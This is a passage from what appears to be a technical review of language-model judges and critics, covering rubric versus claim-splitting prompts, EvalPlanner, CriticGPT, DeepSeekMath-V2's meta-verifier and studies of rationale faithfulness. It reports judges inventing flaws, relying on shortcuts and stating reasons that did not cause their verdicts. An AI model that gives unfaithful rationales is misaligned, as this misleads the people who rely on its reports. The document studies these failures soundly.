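The tests used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two candidate answers per question. One candidate was always a copy of the reference. In TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the other candidate was false. In ASQA, which has ambiguous questions, and QAMPARI, which has questions with many answers, it contained only half of the expected answers. The largest differences were on ASQA:

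| Judge | Splits the answer | One overall rubric | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.75% | 85.00% | 97.50% | 90.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50% | 81.00% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50% | 72.00% | 93.25% | 80.25% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00% | 69.75% | 86.75% | 75.50% |

The judges rarely rejected a copied reference, so the differences come almost entirely from the half answers. GPT-4.1 labelled 16% of the half answers as partial when it split the answer, 46.5% with the rubric, and 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference used 28–29% more tokens than the rubric.

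On QAMPARI, the rubric also beat splitting the answer, by 1.75 to 7 points, but splitting the reference added almost nothing because the rubric already scored above 99%. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer did slightly better for all four judges, though the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. Checking each claim makes sense when an answer contradicts the reference, but not when it leaves something out, because an omission leaves no claim to check.

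The rubric mentioned completeness but the main splitting prompt did not, so Zhang tried another splitting prompt that asked for it. On a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 stayed at 78% with this prompt, compared with 88–94% with three versions of the rubric.

Another control suggests that the output format caused much of the gap. The rubric judge normally filled in a field for "unsupported or missing points". Zhang kept the rubric but replaced this field with the splitting judge's lists of claims. Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 80%, and GPT-4.1 fell from 72% to 62%. When splitting, they had scored 78% and 58%. The sample is small, but having to list omissions may have helped these judges more than judging the answer as a whole did.

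The experiment shows that splitting the answer has no general advantage over a comparably detailed rubric. It did not rerun earlier studies, so it does not establish how much of their gains came from richer prompts.

The ranking also depends on how the answers are labelled. Zhang relabelled 60 of them by hand and accepted nine of the half answers as fully supported. One gave 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, which answers the question, although the reference also covered the amendment's earlier passage. Under the original labels, Opus 4.6 judged 53 answers correctly by splitting the answer, 55 with the rubric and 59 by splitting the reference. Under the new labels, the figures were 54, 52 and 50. The order reversed in the same way for the other two judges tested. The differences are small and depend on one person's labels, and Zhang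 may have seen the judges' verdicts when labelling. But the Sydney Harbour Bridge item raises the same problem, because the answer is complete for someone who only wants to know when construction started.

### Training a judge to plan

Early methods used a prompt to specify how to split the judgment. Branch-Solve-Merge, for example, had a model list criteria for a question, judge the answers on each, and merge the results. Saha and colleagues argued that a prescribed structure suits some tasks badly, because a judge needs criteria such as clarity for an essay but has to check the steps of a mathematical solution. Their judge, EvalPlanner, learns to write a plan for each request, carry it out and then give a verdict.

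Training starts with a general model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and about 22,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse. For mathematics, the worse answer has the wrong result. For general requests, it is a reply to an altered version of the request. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes five plans for a request without seeing the answers, so that a plan can't simply argue for one of them.
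2. It carries out each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order.
3. A judgment counts as good if its verdict is right and bad if its verdict is wrong.
4. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the good judgments.
5. Two rounds of DPO follow on pairs of good and bad judgments, the second with new requests and judgments written by the improved model.

In one example, the request is to extract only a restaurant's name and type from a description of a French pub called The Phoenix. One answer adds the location and price range, and the other gives only the name and "pub". The plan includes a check for unrequested information, which leads the judge to choose the second answer. But the plan also includes a reference answer that gives the type as "French pub", so the judge criticises both answers for leaving out "French". This doubtful criticism applies equally to both answers and doesn't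 change the verdict, but a mistake in a plan could easily count against only one answer.

The full training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 93.9%. Smaller experiments, trained on 2,500 mathematics problems, give a better idea of what the plan contributed:

| Judge built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 84.0% |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2% |
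| Fine-tuned, with a list of criteria as the plan | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuned, with a list of verification questions as the plan | 84.8% |
| Fine-tuned, with a free-form plan | 86.8% |
| Free-form plan, followed by DPO | 90.5% |

The free-form plan beat the list of criteria by 2.9 points, which supports letting the judge choose how to split its work. But the judge fine-tuned to plan and reason scored only 0.6 points higher than the one trained to give a bare verdict. Most of the improvement came with DPO, and there is no comparison with a judge that had the same DPO training but reasoned without a plan. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from planning and how much from learning to reason towards correct verdicts.

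The definition of the training pairs makes it even harder to credit the plan. Saha and colleagues say DPO improves both plans and their execution, but in their formula the good and bad judgments in a pair share the same plan. DPO compares the probabilities of the two texts, so the probability of the shared plan cancels out. Under that definition, DPO directly trains how the judge carries out a plan and changes the plans only indirectly.

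Saha and colleagues also tested the judge on requests with up to five constraints, such as a word limit, where one answer met every constraint and the other did not. Position-consistent accuracy rose from 52.2% for the untrained Llama-3.3 model to 65.4% for EvalPlanner. EvalPlanner's accuracy fell from 72.3% at the simplest level to 57.6% at the level with the most constraints. A plan can remind a judge to check each constraint, but each added constraint gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

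### Training a judge to write its own principles

DeepSeek's generalist reward model learns to choose criteria, called principles, for each question. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether principles help models without this training. GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult chat was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with its own. Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on the same test rose from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles, but its accuracy on a test of following instructions fell from 56.1% to 55.8%.

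Selected principles worked better, raising the two models to 77.8% and 68.0% on difficult chat. But Liu, Wang and colleagues selected them by keeping those that led GPT-4o to the known right answer. A judge in ordinary use can't filter its principles this way, so these figures show what good principles could achieve but don't indicate how well a judge would do with principles it writes itself.

They then trained Gemma-2-27B to write principles, critique each answer against them, and score each answer from 1 to 10. In the first stage, the model learned from examples written by a larger DeepSeek model. They discarded examples whose scores picked the wrong answer, along with cases that the larger model got right on all three attempts, which they considered too easy. For some examples, they told the larger model which answer was best. It then reached the right verdict more often but sometimes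 cut its critique short, especially on reasoning problems.

The second stage used GRPO. A judgment received a reward of 1 if it scored the best answer highest and −1 otherwise, with no separate reward for good principles or accurate criticism.

The finished judge averaged 69.9% across four sets of test results, and 67.5% without the principles. This 2.4-point loss is the most direct evidence here that choosing criteria helps a trained judge, and it is larger than the 1.1-point gain from the GRPO stage. But Liu, Wang and colleagues did not test whether other reasoning of the same length would help as much as the principles.

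A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Another judge, trained from the same Gemma model to reason and choose between two answers without a separate step for writing principles, averaged 67.8%. It also differed in format and could learn only from pairs during GRPO, so the 2.1-point gap can't all be due to the principles.

Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that principles should also make repeated judgments more useful, because each attempt can consider different criteria. When the scores from eight judgments per case were added together, the judge averaged 70.6% with principles and 68.0% without. This 2.6-point gap is hardly larger than the 2.4-point gap for a single judgment, so there is little sign that principles increased the benefit of repeating the judgment.

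## Error identification: finding real flaws without inventing others

To identify an error properly, a judge must find a flaw that exists, say where it is, and weigh its seriousness correctly. DeepSeek's reward depended only on the scores, so its judge was not penalised for citing a flaw that an answer didn't have.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a critique that meets all three. The critique is of a solution to an olympiad problem that relies on the equation rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0 and claims that every root other than 1 has an absolute value below 1. It locates the error in the third step and gives k = 2 as a counterexample, since the equation then factors into (r − 1)(r + 2) = 0 and has −2 as a root. It calls the error fatal because the rest of the argument depends on the claim. A worse critique might have blamed a later step that used the false claim correctly,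 or dismissed the error as a slip.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a judge reviews 100 answers, of which 20 are flawed. It catches 80% of the flawed answers and wrongly faults 15% of the sound ones (the numbers are invented):

| | Judge reports a flaw | Judge reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound answers | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

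The judge reports flaws in 28 answers, and 12 of those reports (43%) are false. It judges 84 answers correctly, only four more than a judge that never reports a flaw.

The share of a judge's alarms that are false depends heavily on how common flaws are. For the same judge, 16% of alarms would be false if half the answers were flawed, and 78% would be false if only 5 in 100 were. Test sets often contain many more errors than ordinary work does, so a judge's alarms can be less reliable in use than on a benchmark.

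### Altered steps in sound solutions

To measure missed and invented errors separately, *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems. People had marked every step in these solutions as correct. A language model then rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. For example, the model might change "add 19x" to "subtract 19x", or "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true but breaks the argument.

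In one test, the judge read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the other, it read the whole solution and named the faulty step or reported that there was none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One step at a time** | | | |
| Altered steps rejected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
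| Sound steps rejected | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Whole solution** | | | |
| Altered solutions faulted | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Altered step named correctly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Sound solutions faulted | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected more altered steps than the other two judges, but it also rejected nearly three times as many sound steps. All three found whole solutions much harder to judge, partly because each extra step is another chance for a false alarm. If 20 of 100 solutions were flawed, a judge with o4-mini's rates would raise about 51 alarms. About 32 would be false, and only 14 would identify the right step.

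Some of the wrongly named steps were close to the real error. Between 76% and 81% of the faults that the judges reported in altered solutions were within two steps of the real error, including exact matches. The judges tended to name a step that came too early, and Mittal and Arike suggest that they were stopping at the first step that looked suspicious.

The alterations that o4-mini missed contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught. It detected 93% to 95% of changes to a single number or operator, but only 81% of the 37 steps with more extensive rewording. A judge can catch a changed number by recalculating, which is harder to do with a reworded sentence that still sounds right. When o4-mini accepted an altered step, it tended to assert that the step "directly follows" without showing a check.

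All three judges were also poor at noticing missing work. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. The judges gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see the full solution and which steps were missing. That reference score comes from a model too, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Newer judges still miss many errors. *Reasoning Jury* tested judges on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to difficult competition problems in which people labelled each step. Of the steps Claude Opus 4.6 flagged, 81.7% were wrong, but it found only 62.5% of all the wrong steps. For GPT-5.4, both figures were around 80%.

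About 42% of the steps in Hard2Verify are wrong. Claude Opus 4.6's results imply that it marked about 10% of the correct steps as wrong. If only 5% of steps were wrong and the model caught errors and flagged correct steps at the same rates, about three in four of the steps it flagged would be correct.

Wang and colleagues also combined the findings of several judges. One copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b did worse than Claude Opus 4.6, but three copies combined outscored it at no more than 16% of its cost. Combining judges helped mostly by catching errors that a single judge had missed.

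### Correct code that judges reject

A prompt that asks a judge to explain and repair faults can make it report more faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to decide whether each program met a written requirement. The shortest prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program as well.

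The table gives results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. Each cell shows three rates, first for a yes-or-no answer alone, then for an answer with an explanation, and then for an answer with an explanation and a fix.

| Judge | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 58.5% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 34.1% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 1.2% → 0.6% |
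| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 23.2% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 7.3% → 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 86.6% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.7% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 31.1% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 14.6% → 4.9% |

GPT-4o caught four more buggy programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. All five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, on this set and the other two. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects.

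Every prompt asked for the yes or no first, so these results do not show that reasoning before a verdict causes false alarms. The judge wrote its explanation afterwards, so only the request for an explanation could have influenced the verdict. The longest prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have suggested there was a fault to find.

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since a short requirement can have more than one plausible reading. But the programs and requirements stayed the same across prompts, so ambiguity alone can't explain the increase.

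Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that language models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1%, it added a requirement that the task didn't contain. It alleged a boundary mistake, such as stopping one item too soon, in 13.2% and misread the requirement in 11.7%.

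Judges also invented details when they correctly rejected buggy code. In one example, a function counts a number's digits by removing them one at a time. It should stop at 0, but the bug makes it stop at 12. The judge identified the faulty condition and correctly explained that the loop ends too early for 12345, which becomes 12 after three removals. It then claimed that the loop also ends too early for 11223305, but that number never becomes 12, so the loop would run forever.

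Jin and Chen marked the cause in this explanation as wrong because it described the bug as missing logic, when the bug was labelled as a wrong value. By this measure, GPT-4o named the right type of bug in 59.1% of the buggy HumanEval programs it rejected. The example suggests that this figure understates how often GPT-4o found the real bug, since a judge can find the faulty condition and still choose a different category for it.

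One remedy is to run the judge's proposed fix. Jin and Chen tested the original and "fixed" programs and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed. The false rejection rate on HumanEval, averaged over the five models, fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while most models accepted slightly more buggy programs. However, this method used the benchmark's own tests, which largely settle whether a program is correct, so a reviewer who had tests that good would have much less need for a judge.

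### Finding the right step without checking

A judge can correctly locate an error without checking anything. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied tests in which a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. In one run of a text game, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step noted that the book wasn't there. A judge has to compare the two steps to identify this error by checking.

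Such failures in the benchmark were produced by inserting a misleading instruction at one step and letting the run continue. In the 311 text-game runs, the log recorded no reasoning after the inserted error, so always picking the last step with reasoning would give the right answer in 310 of them.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned small models on the benchmark's labels, and these judges identified the step containing the error at least 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then filled the blank steps after each error with plausible reasoning and left the error unchanged. Accuracy fell by 98 to 99 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter judges and by 31 to 36 points for the 8-billion-parameter judges. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.

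The fine-tuned judges had therefore learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. The general-purpose judges used the content of the reasoning, since removing it lowered their scores by 42 to 46 points. But a simple classifier found every error by using only the words in one step at a time, so these judges could have answered correctly without comparing steps.

Inserted errors may be easier to spot because of how they are worded. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of errors that agents made themselves. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the agents' own. Both methods had an overall accuracy of 50.3% because about two-thirds of the errors were inserted. The comparison is imperfect, since all the coding failures were inserted and most natural failures came from agentic tasks. Still, it is a reason for caution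 about C²-Faith, where a model wrote every error.

### How serious a flaw is

A judge that locates a real flaw can still give the wrong score if it misjudges how much the flaw matters. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 224 student answers from real high-school mathematics exams. Four strong models received the problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme and the student's answer, and analysed the steps before giving a score. For comparison, the models also graded 224 solutions to the same problems, written by language models imitating students.

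| Grader | Same score as the expert | Off by at least 2 points | Off by at least 2 points on model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |
| Second human grader, on 50 answers | 82.0% | 0% | Not tested |

The second human grader's results show that the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently. The model judges had the same scheme and wrote out their reasoning, but even the best one was at least two points off the expert's score on more than a quarter of the answers. The study didn't test the judges without written reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning helped.

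Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26 cases, the judge and the human graders mainly disagreed about how serious an error was. The judge often gave partial credit for work that followed a calculation mistake, while the human graders deducted marks as the scheme required. In 20 cases, they disagreed about rigour, and the judge tended to overlook gaps that the human graders penalised. The other 18 cases involved unusual layout or skipped steps.

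How many marks to deduct for a flaw is partly a convention. Some examiners give credit for correct work after an early slip, and a judge that does the same hasn't necessarily misunderstood the mathematics. Human graders may also share habits that the marking scheme doesn't spell out. Showing a judge examples graded by the same experts might therefore help more than asking it to reason harder, though Mao and colleagues did not report testing this.

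All four judges did better on the model-written solutions than on the students' solutions. Restyling the text didn't close the gap, so untidy student prose is probably not the main cause. Students seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. A judge that does well on model-written errors may therefore do much worse on student work.

### CriticGPT and the trade-off between missed and invented bugs

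OpenAI trained an early critic of this kind, CriticGPT, to help people review code written by ChatGPT. To get training examples with known flaws, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

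Contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. Knowing the inserted bug made it easier for them to tell whether a critique had found it. A reward model learned to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to look for.

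CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. But it invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than the reviewers. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

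reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques. In a made-up example, one critique has two comments and a reward-model score of 2.0, while another has five comments and a score of 1.4. With λ = 0.1, the short critique has the higher total, 2.2 to 1.9. With λ = 0.3, the long one does, 2.9 to 2.6. A developer can therefore use λ to choose between missing more bugs and inventing more, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training.

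Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false bugs. They often deleted its suggestions, which suggests that people can usefully filter a critic's output even when they find fewer bugs on their own.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. CriticGPT was therefore good at finding answers worth rechecking, but about three-quarters of its reports did not reveal a serious problem. Seeing the critique may also have persuaded some reviewers to give a lower rating.

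### Checking the checker

CriticGPT relied on people to tell real bugs from invented ones. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this for mathematical proofs. They began with a verifier that reads a proof without a reference solution, describes any flaws and gives a score. The score is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a mostly correct proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed proof.

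Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs, and the verifier trained on them with GRPO. Its reward was

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's. R_format is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise. Like JudgeLRM's reward, this one doesn't depend on the verifier's reasons, so a verifier that scores a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if it invents the flaw.

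Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses as well. They used these grades to train a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating became a third factor in the reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The table shows how this changes the reward in four invented cases, each with the correct format:

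| Case | True score | Verifier's score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad proof, real flaw reported | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad proof, invented flaw reported | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad proof, fatal flaw treated as minor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sound proof, invented flaw reported | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The training seems to have made its stated reasons more truthful. But the quality ratings came from the same meta-verifier used to train the verifier, so part of the gain could come from learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Ratings by mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

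A reliable meta-verifier also makes repeated checking more useful. Suppose that, on each independent attempt, a verifier has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a bad proof and a 10% chance of inventing one in a sound proof. Over eight attempts, it would find the real flaw at least once 94% of the time, but would also fault a sound proof at least once 57% of the time. If a meta-verifier correctly confirmed 90% of real flaws and rejected 90% of invented ones, those figures would become 92% and 8%.

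Shao and colleagues used this approach to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof several times. The meta-verifier then checked every analysis that reported a flaw, and a majority vote decided whether the analysis was valid. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were judged valid, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw was judged valid, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figure.

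The finished system, a single model that both wrote and checked proofs, fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so this result doesn't depend on the system's own scores. It is good evidence that the model's checks helped it find and repair flaws, although the system also used a great deal of computation. The result doesn't show how much the system gained from the meta-verifier, which checked the reported flaws, because no otherwise identical system was trained without it for comparison.

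The method may be harder to use outside mathematics. A proof contains nearly everything needed to check it, and mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a gap. To check a reported error in a medical answer, the meta-verifier might need a fact that neither model knows. A complaint about an essay's slow opening may be a matter of taste, which makes it hard to label as real or invented. Shao and colleagues tested their method only on competition-style mathematics, with experts available to grade both the proofs and the criticisms.

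## Justification: whether the stated reasons support the verdict and produced it

DeepSeekMath-V2 used a second model to check whether the flaws its verifier reported were real and serious enough to justify the score. This check couldn't show whether those flaws led the verifier to give that score, since a judge can reach a verdict for one reason and state a different one in its explanation.

A rationale is persuasive if a reader believes the verdict after reading it. It supports the verdict if its reasons are true, relevant, and strong enough to make the verdict reasonable. It causes the verdict if the judge would have chosen differently without the rationale.

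The invented examples below use the earlier question about a train that leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. Answer A correctly gives the arrival time as 16:15, answer B gives 16:05, and the judge picks A.

| Property | Rationale | Why it has only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Persuades | "A has plainly allowed for every stage of the journey, so its time can be trusted." | The judge always picks the first answer and wrote this afterwards. A trusting reader may accept it, but it contains no evidence about the time. |
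| Supports | "14:40 + 95 = 16:15." | The sum is right, but the judge had already picked A for coming first. A reader who adds the digits gets 15:35 and doesn't believe it. |
| Causes | "A's time is later, and trains often run late." | The judge wrote this before choosing and would otherwise have picked B. It is a bad reason, and few readers would accept it. |

A reader's trust is weak evidence that the stated reasons support the verdict or produced it. *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online study of 68 people checking factual claims, found that correct rationales increased trust in a model, but so did wording that expressed certainty, which adds no evidence.

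### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

One way to test whether a judge's reasons support its verdict is to see whether they match the reasons given by people who judged the same answers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure based on this idea, called Rationale Consistency. It uses 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, whose annotators had explained their preferences. GPT-5 split these explanations into separate points, with three to seven per comparison and an average of 4.37.

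The judge lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second model scores how fully the judge's reasons cover each human point, from 0 to 1. A vague complaint that doesn't locate the problem scores 0. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single sweeping criticism can't count several times. The measure is

RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / hₖ

where N is the number of comparisons, hₖ is the number of human points in comparison k, and Sₖ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives. If people made four points and the judge covered one fully, half covered another and missed two, its score for that comparison would be 1.5 / 4 = 0.375.

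In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, and added "count limit 100". Answer A had four slogans with hashtags. Answer B had three labelled options under a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B and made four points:

- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements.
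- A exceeds 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, so a test of accuracy would score both as correct. o3 matched three of the four points, missing only the hashtags, while o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised B for stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters, using emojis and labelling its options. It took B's heading as evidence of compliance, and nothing in its reasons suggests that it counted anything.

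Wang, Liu and colleagues found the same difference on a larger scale when they tested 19 models. The best reached a Rationale Consistency of only about 0.4. On this measure, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro, although the models in each pair were about equally accurate.

The scores were almost identical whether Qwen3 Plus or the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did the matching (R² = 0.983). The ranking of judges also stayed similar on a creative-writing set with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

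Wang, Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", meaning only that a judge reaches the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The test doesn't examine a judge's goals, so o3-mini's weak reasons aren't evidence that it intended to deceive anyone.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

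A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. Suppose a judge finds the decisive difference in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be lucky guesses. By contrast, a model that solved 60% of a set of mathematics problems and guessed among a thousand possible answers on the rest would get fewer than one in a thousand of its right answers by luck.

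In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted how often a right verdict on HelpSteer3 pairs came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. By contrast, on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model.

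One of their examples concerns the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly preferred the first answer, but wrote that both were factually correct and that the first was better organised. It missed the second answer's main fault, which according to the human critique was blaming the revolution mostly on Louis XVI's weakness.

The two rates use different standards, which may explain part of the gap. For mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution. For preferences, it compared each critique with a human one, so "flawed" could simply mean that the judge's reason differed from the human's.

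Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 45 correctly when it compared their main points with those of the human critique, and 36 when it had no human critique to compare them with. GPT-4o-mini classified 36 correctly with the human critique and 13 without it. Models evidently need a reference critique to tell a sound critique from an unsound one, much as the judges in *No Free Labels* needed a correct reference. Even with the human critique, Gemini's four errors in 49 make a rate of 26% uncertain by several points.

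### Whether human reasons are a fair standard

The advertisement example shows that human reasons can be debatable. The user's "count limit 100" doesn't specify characters or words. Answer A has about 65 words, so it meets a limit of 100 words. If the limit is 100 characters per slogan, three of the four slogans exceed it, but only because of their hashtags. A judge that interpreted the limit as a word count would have lost credit for a reasonable interpretation.

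When Wang, Liu and colleagues prepared the human reasons, they told GPT-5 to keep only points about problems, so a judge gets no credit for correctly explaining what an answer did well. GPT-5 also discarded points on which the annotators contradicted each other, although such disagreement may mean that the comparison is close.

In another of their examples, the judge gets no credit for a valid point. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have described himself as "mesmerized". GPT-5, the judge, objected that the answer had overlooked Douglas Hurd, another of Thatcher's ministers. An annotator had also noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but that comment was removed as extraneous during preparation. GPT-5 still scored 100% because it matched the three remaining points.

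People would not score 100% on this measure either. The list for the Thatcher question combines comments from three annotators. Judging by the published comments, one of them complained only that the "mesmerized" remark had no source. That annotator would have matched one of the three points and scored 33%. The judge is also allowed at most five reasons, so it cannot score 100% when there are more than five human points. With seven, a perfect list would score 71%.

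A score of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are bad. Interpreting the score requires knowing how well one careful person's reasons would match another's, and the main results don't include that figure. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is easier to interpret, because the same lists and the same limit of five reasons applied to both. It suggests that o3 identified more of what people noticed. A comparison of texts can't show whether o3 chose B because of those things.

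### Changing the labels while keeping the texts the same

To find out what causes a verdict, an experimenter has to change something the judge sees. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed information that should not affect the verdict. They had one model write two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so the summaries were almost equally good. They then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as produced by older software that extracts sentences. In some trials they swapped the labels, and in others they removed them.

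Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged the summaries under three prompts. The first called for a verdict and a brief explanation. The second added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Under the third, the judge first had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations. It then had to score the summaries and choose between them using only those notes, which it could no longer edit.

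The table gives the range across the five judges.

| | Direct verdict | With criteria | Notes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases called a tie, with no labels | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed after a correction of swapped labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards a summary padded with redundant text | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |

Correcting the labels changed most verdicts under the first two prompts, even though the summaries stayed the same. An explanation that cited only the summaries would have left out whatever changed the verdict. But the correction may have implied that a new verdict was wanted, regardless of the labels. The notes-first judges changed their verdicts less often partly because they usually called a tie, and a judge that rates two texts as equal has little reason to switch.

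The padding result is better evidence of a bad influence on the verdict. Repeating what a summary already says makes it less concise, yet judges moved towards the padded version, and moved further when the prompt listed criteria that included conciseness. The notes-first prompt nearly removed the effect, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was because the evidence came before the verdict. The criteria prompt, as published, asked for the verdict before the explanation, while the notes-first prompt changed the order and also added three separate steps and a rule against new evidence.

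Tapwal and colleagues also looked for rationalisation, in which a judge rewrites its explanation to fit a label even when its verdict stays the same. This evidence is weaker. They report that explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite), using the formula

δ = (1 − cos) / 2

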